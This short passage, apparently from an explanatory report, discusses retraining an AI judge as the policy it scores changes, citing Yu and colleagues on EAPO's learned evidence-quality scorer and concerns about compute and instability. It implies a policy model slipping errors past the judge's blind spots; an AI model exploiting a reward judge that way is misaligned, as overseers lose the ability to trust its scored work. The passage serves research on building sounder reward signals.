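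Developers could also retrain the judge as the policy changes. According to Yu and colleagues, EAPO does this with a learned model that scores evidence quality. They object to the computation it takes and consider learned rewards prone to instability. The judge's new training data would also have to come from a source that can identify the errors the judge missed, such as a reader who knows the document or a program that planted the correction.
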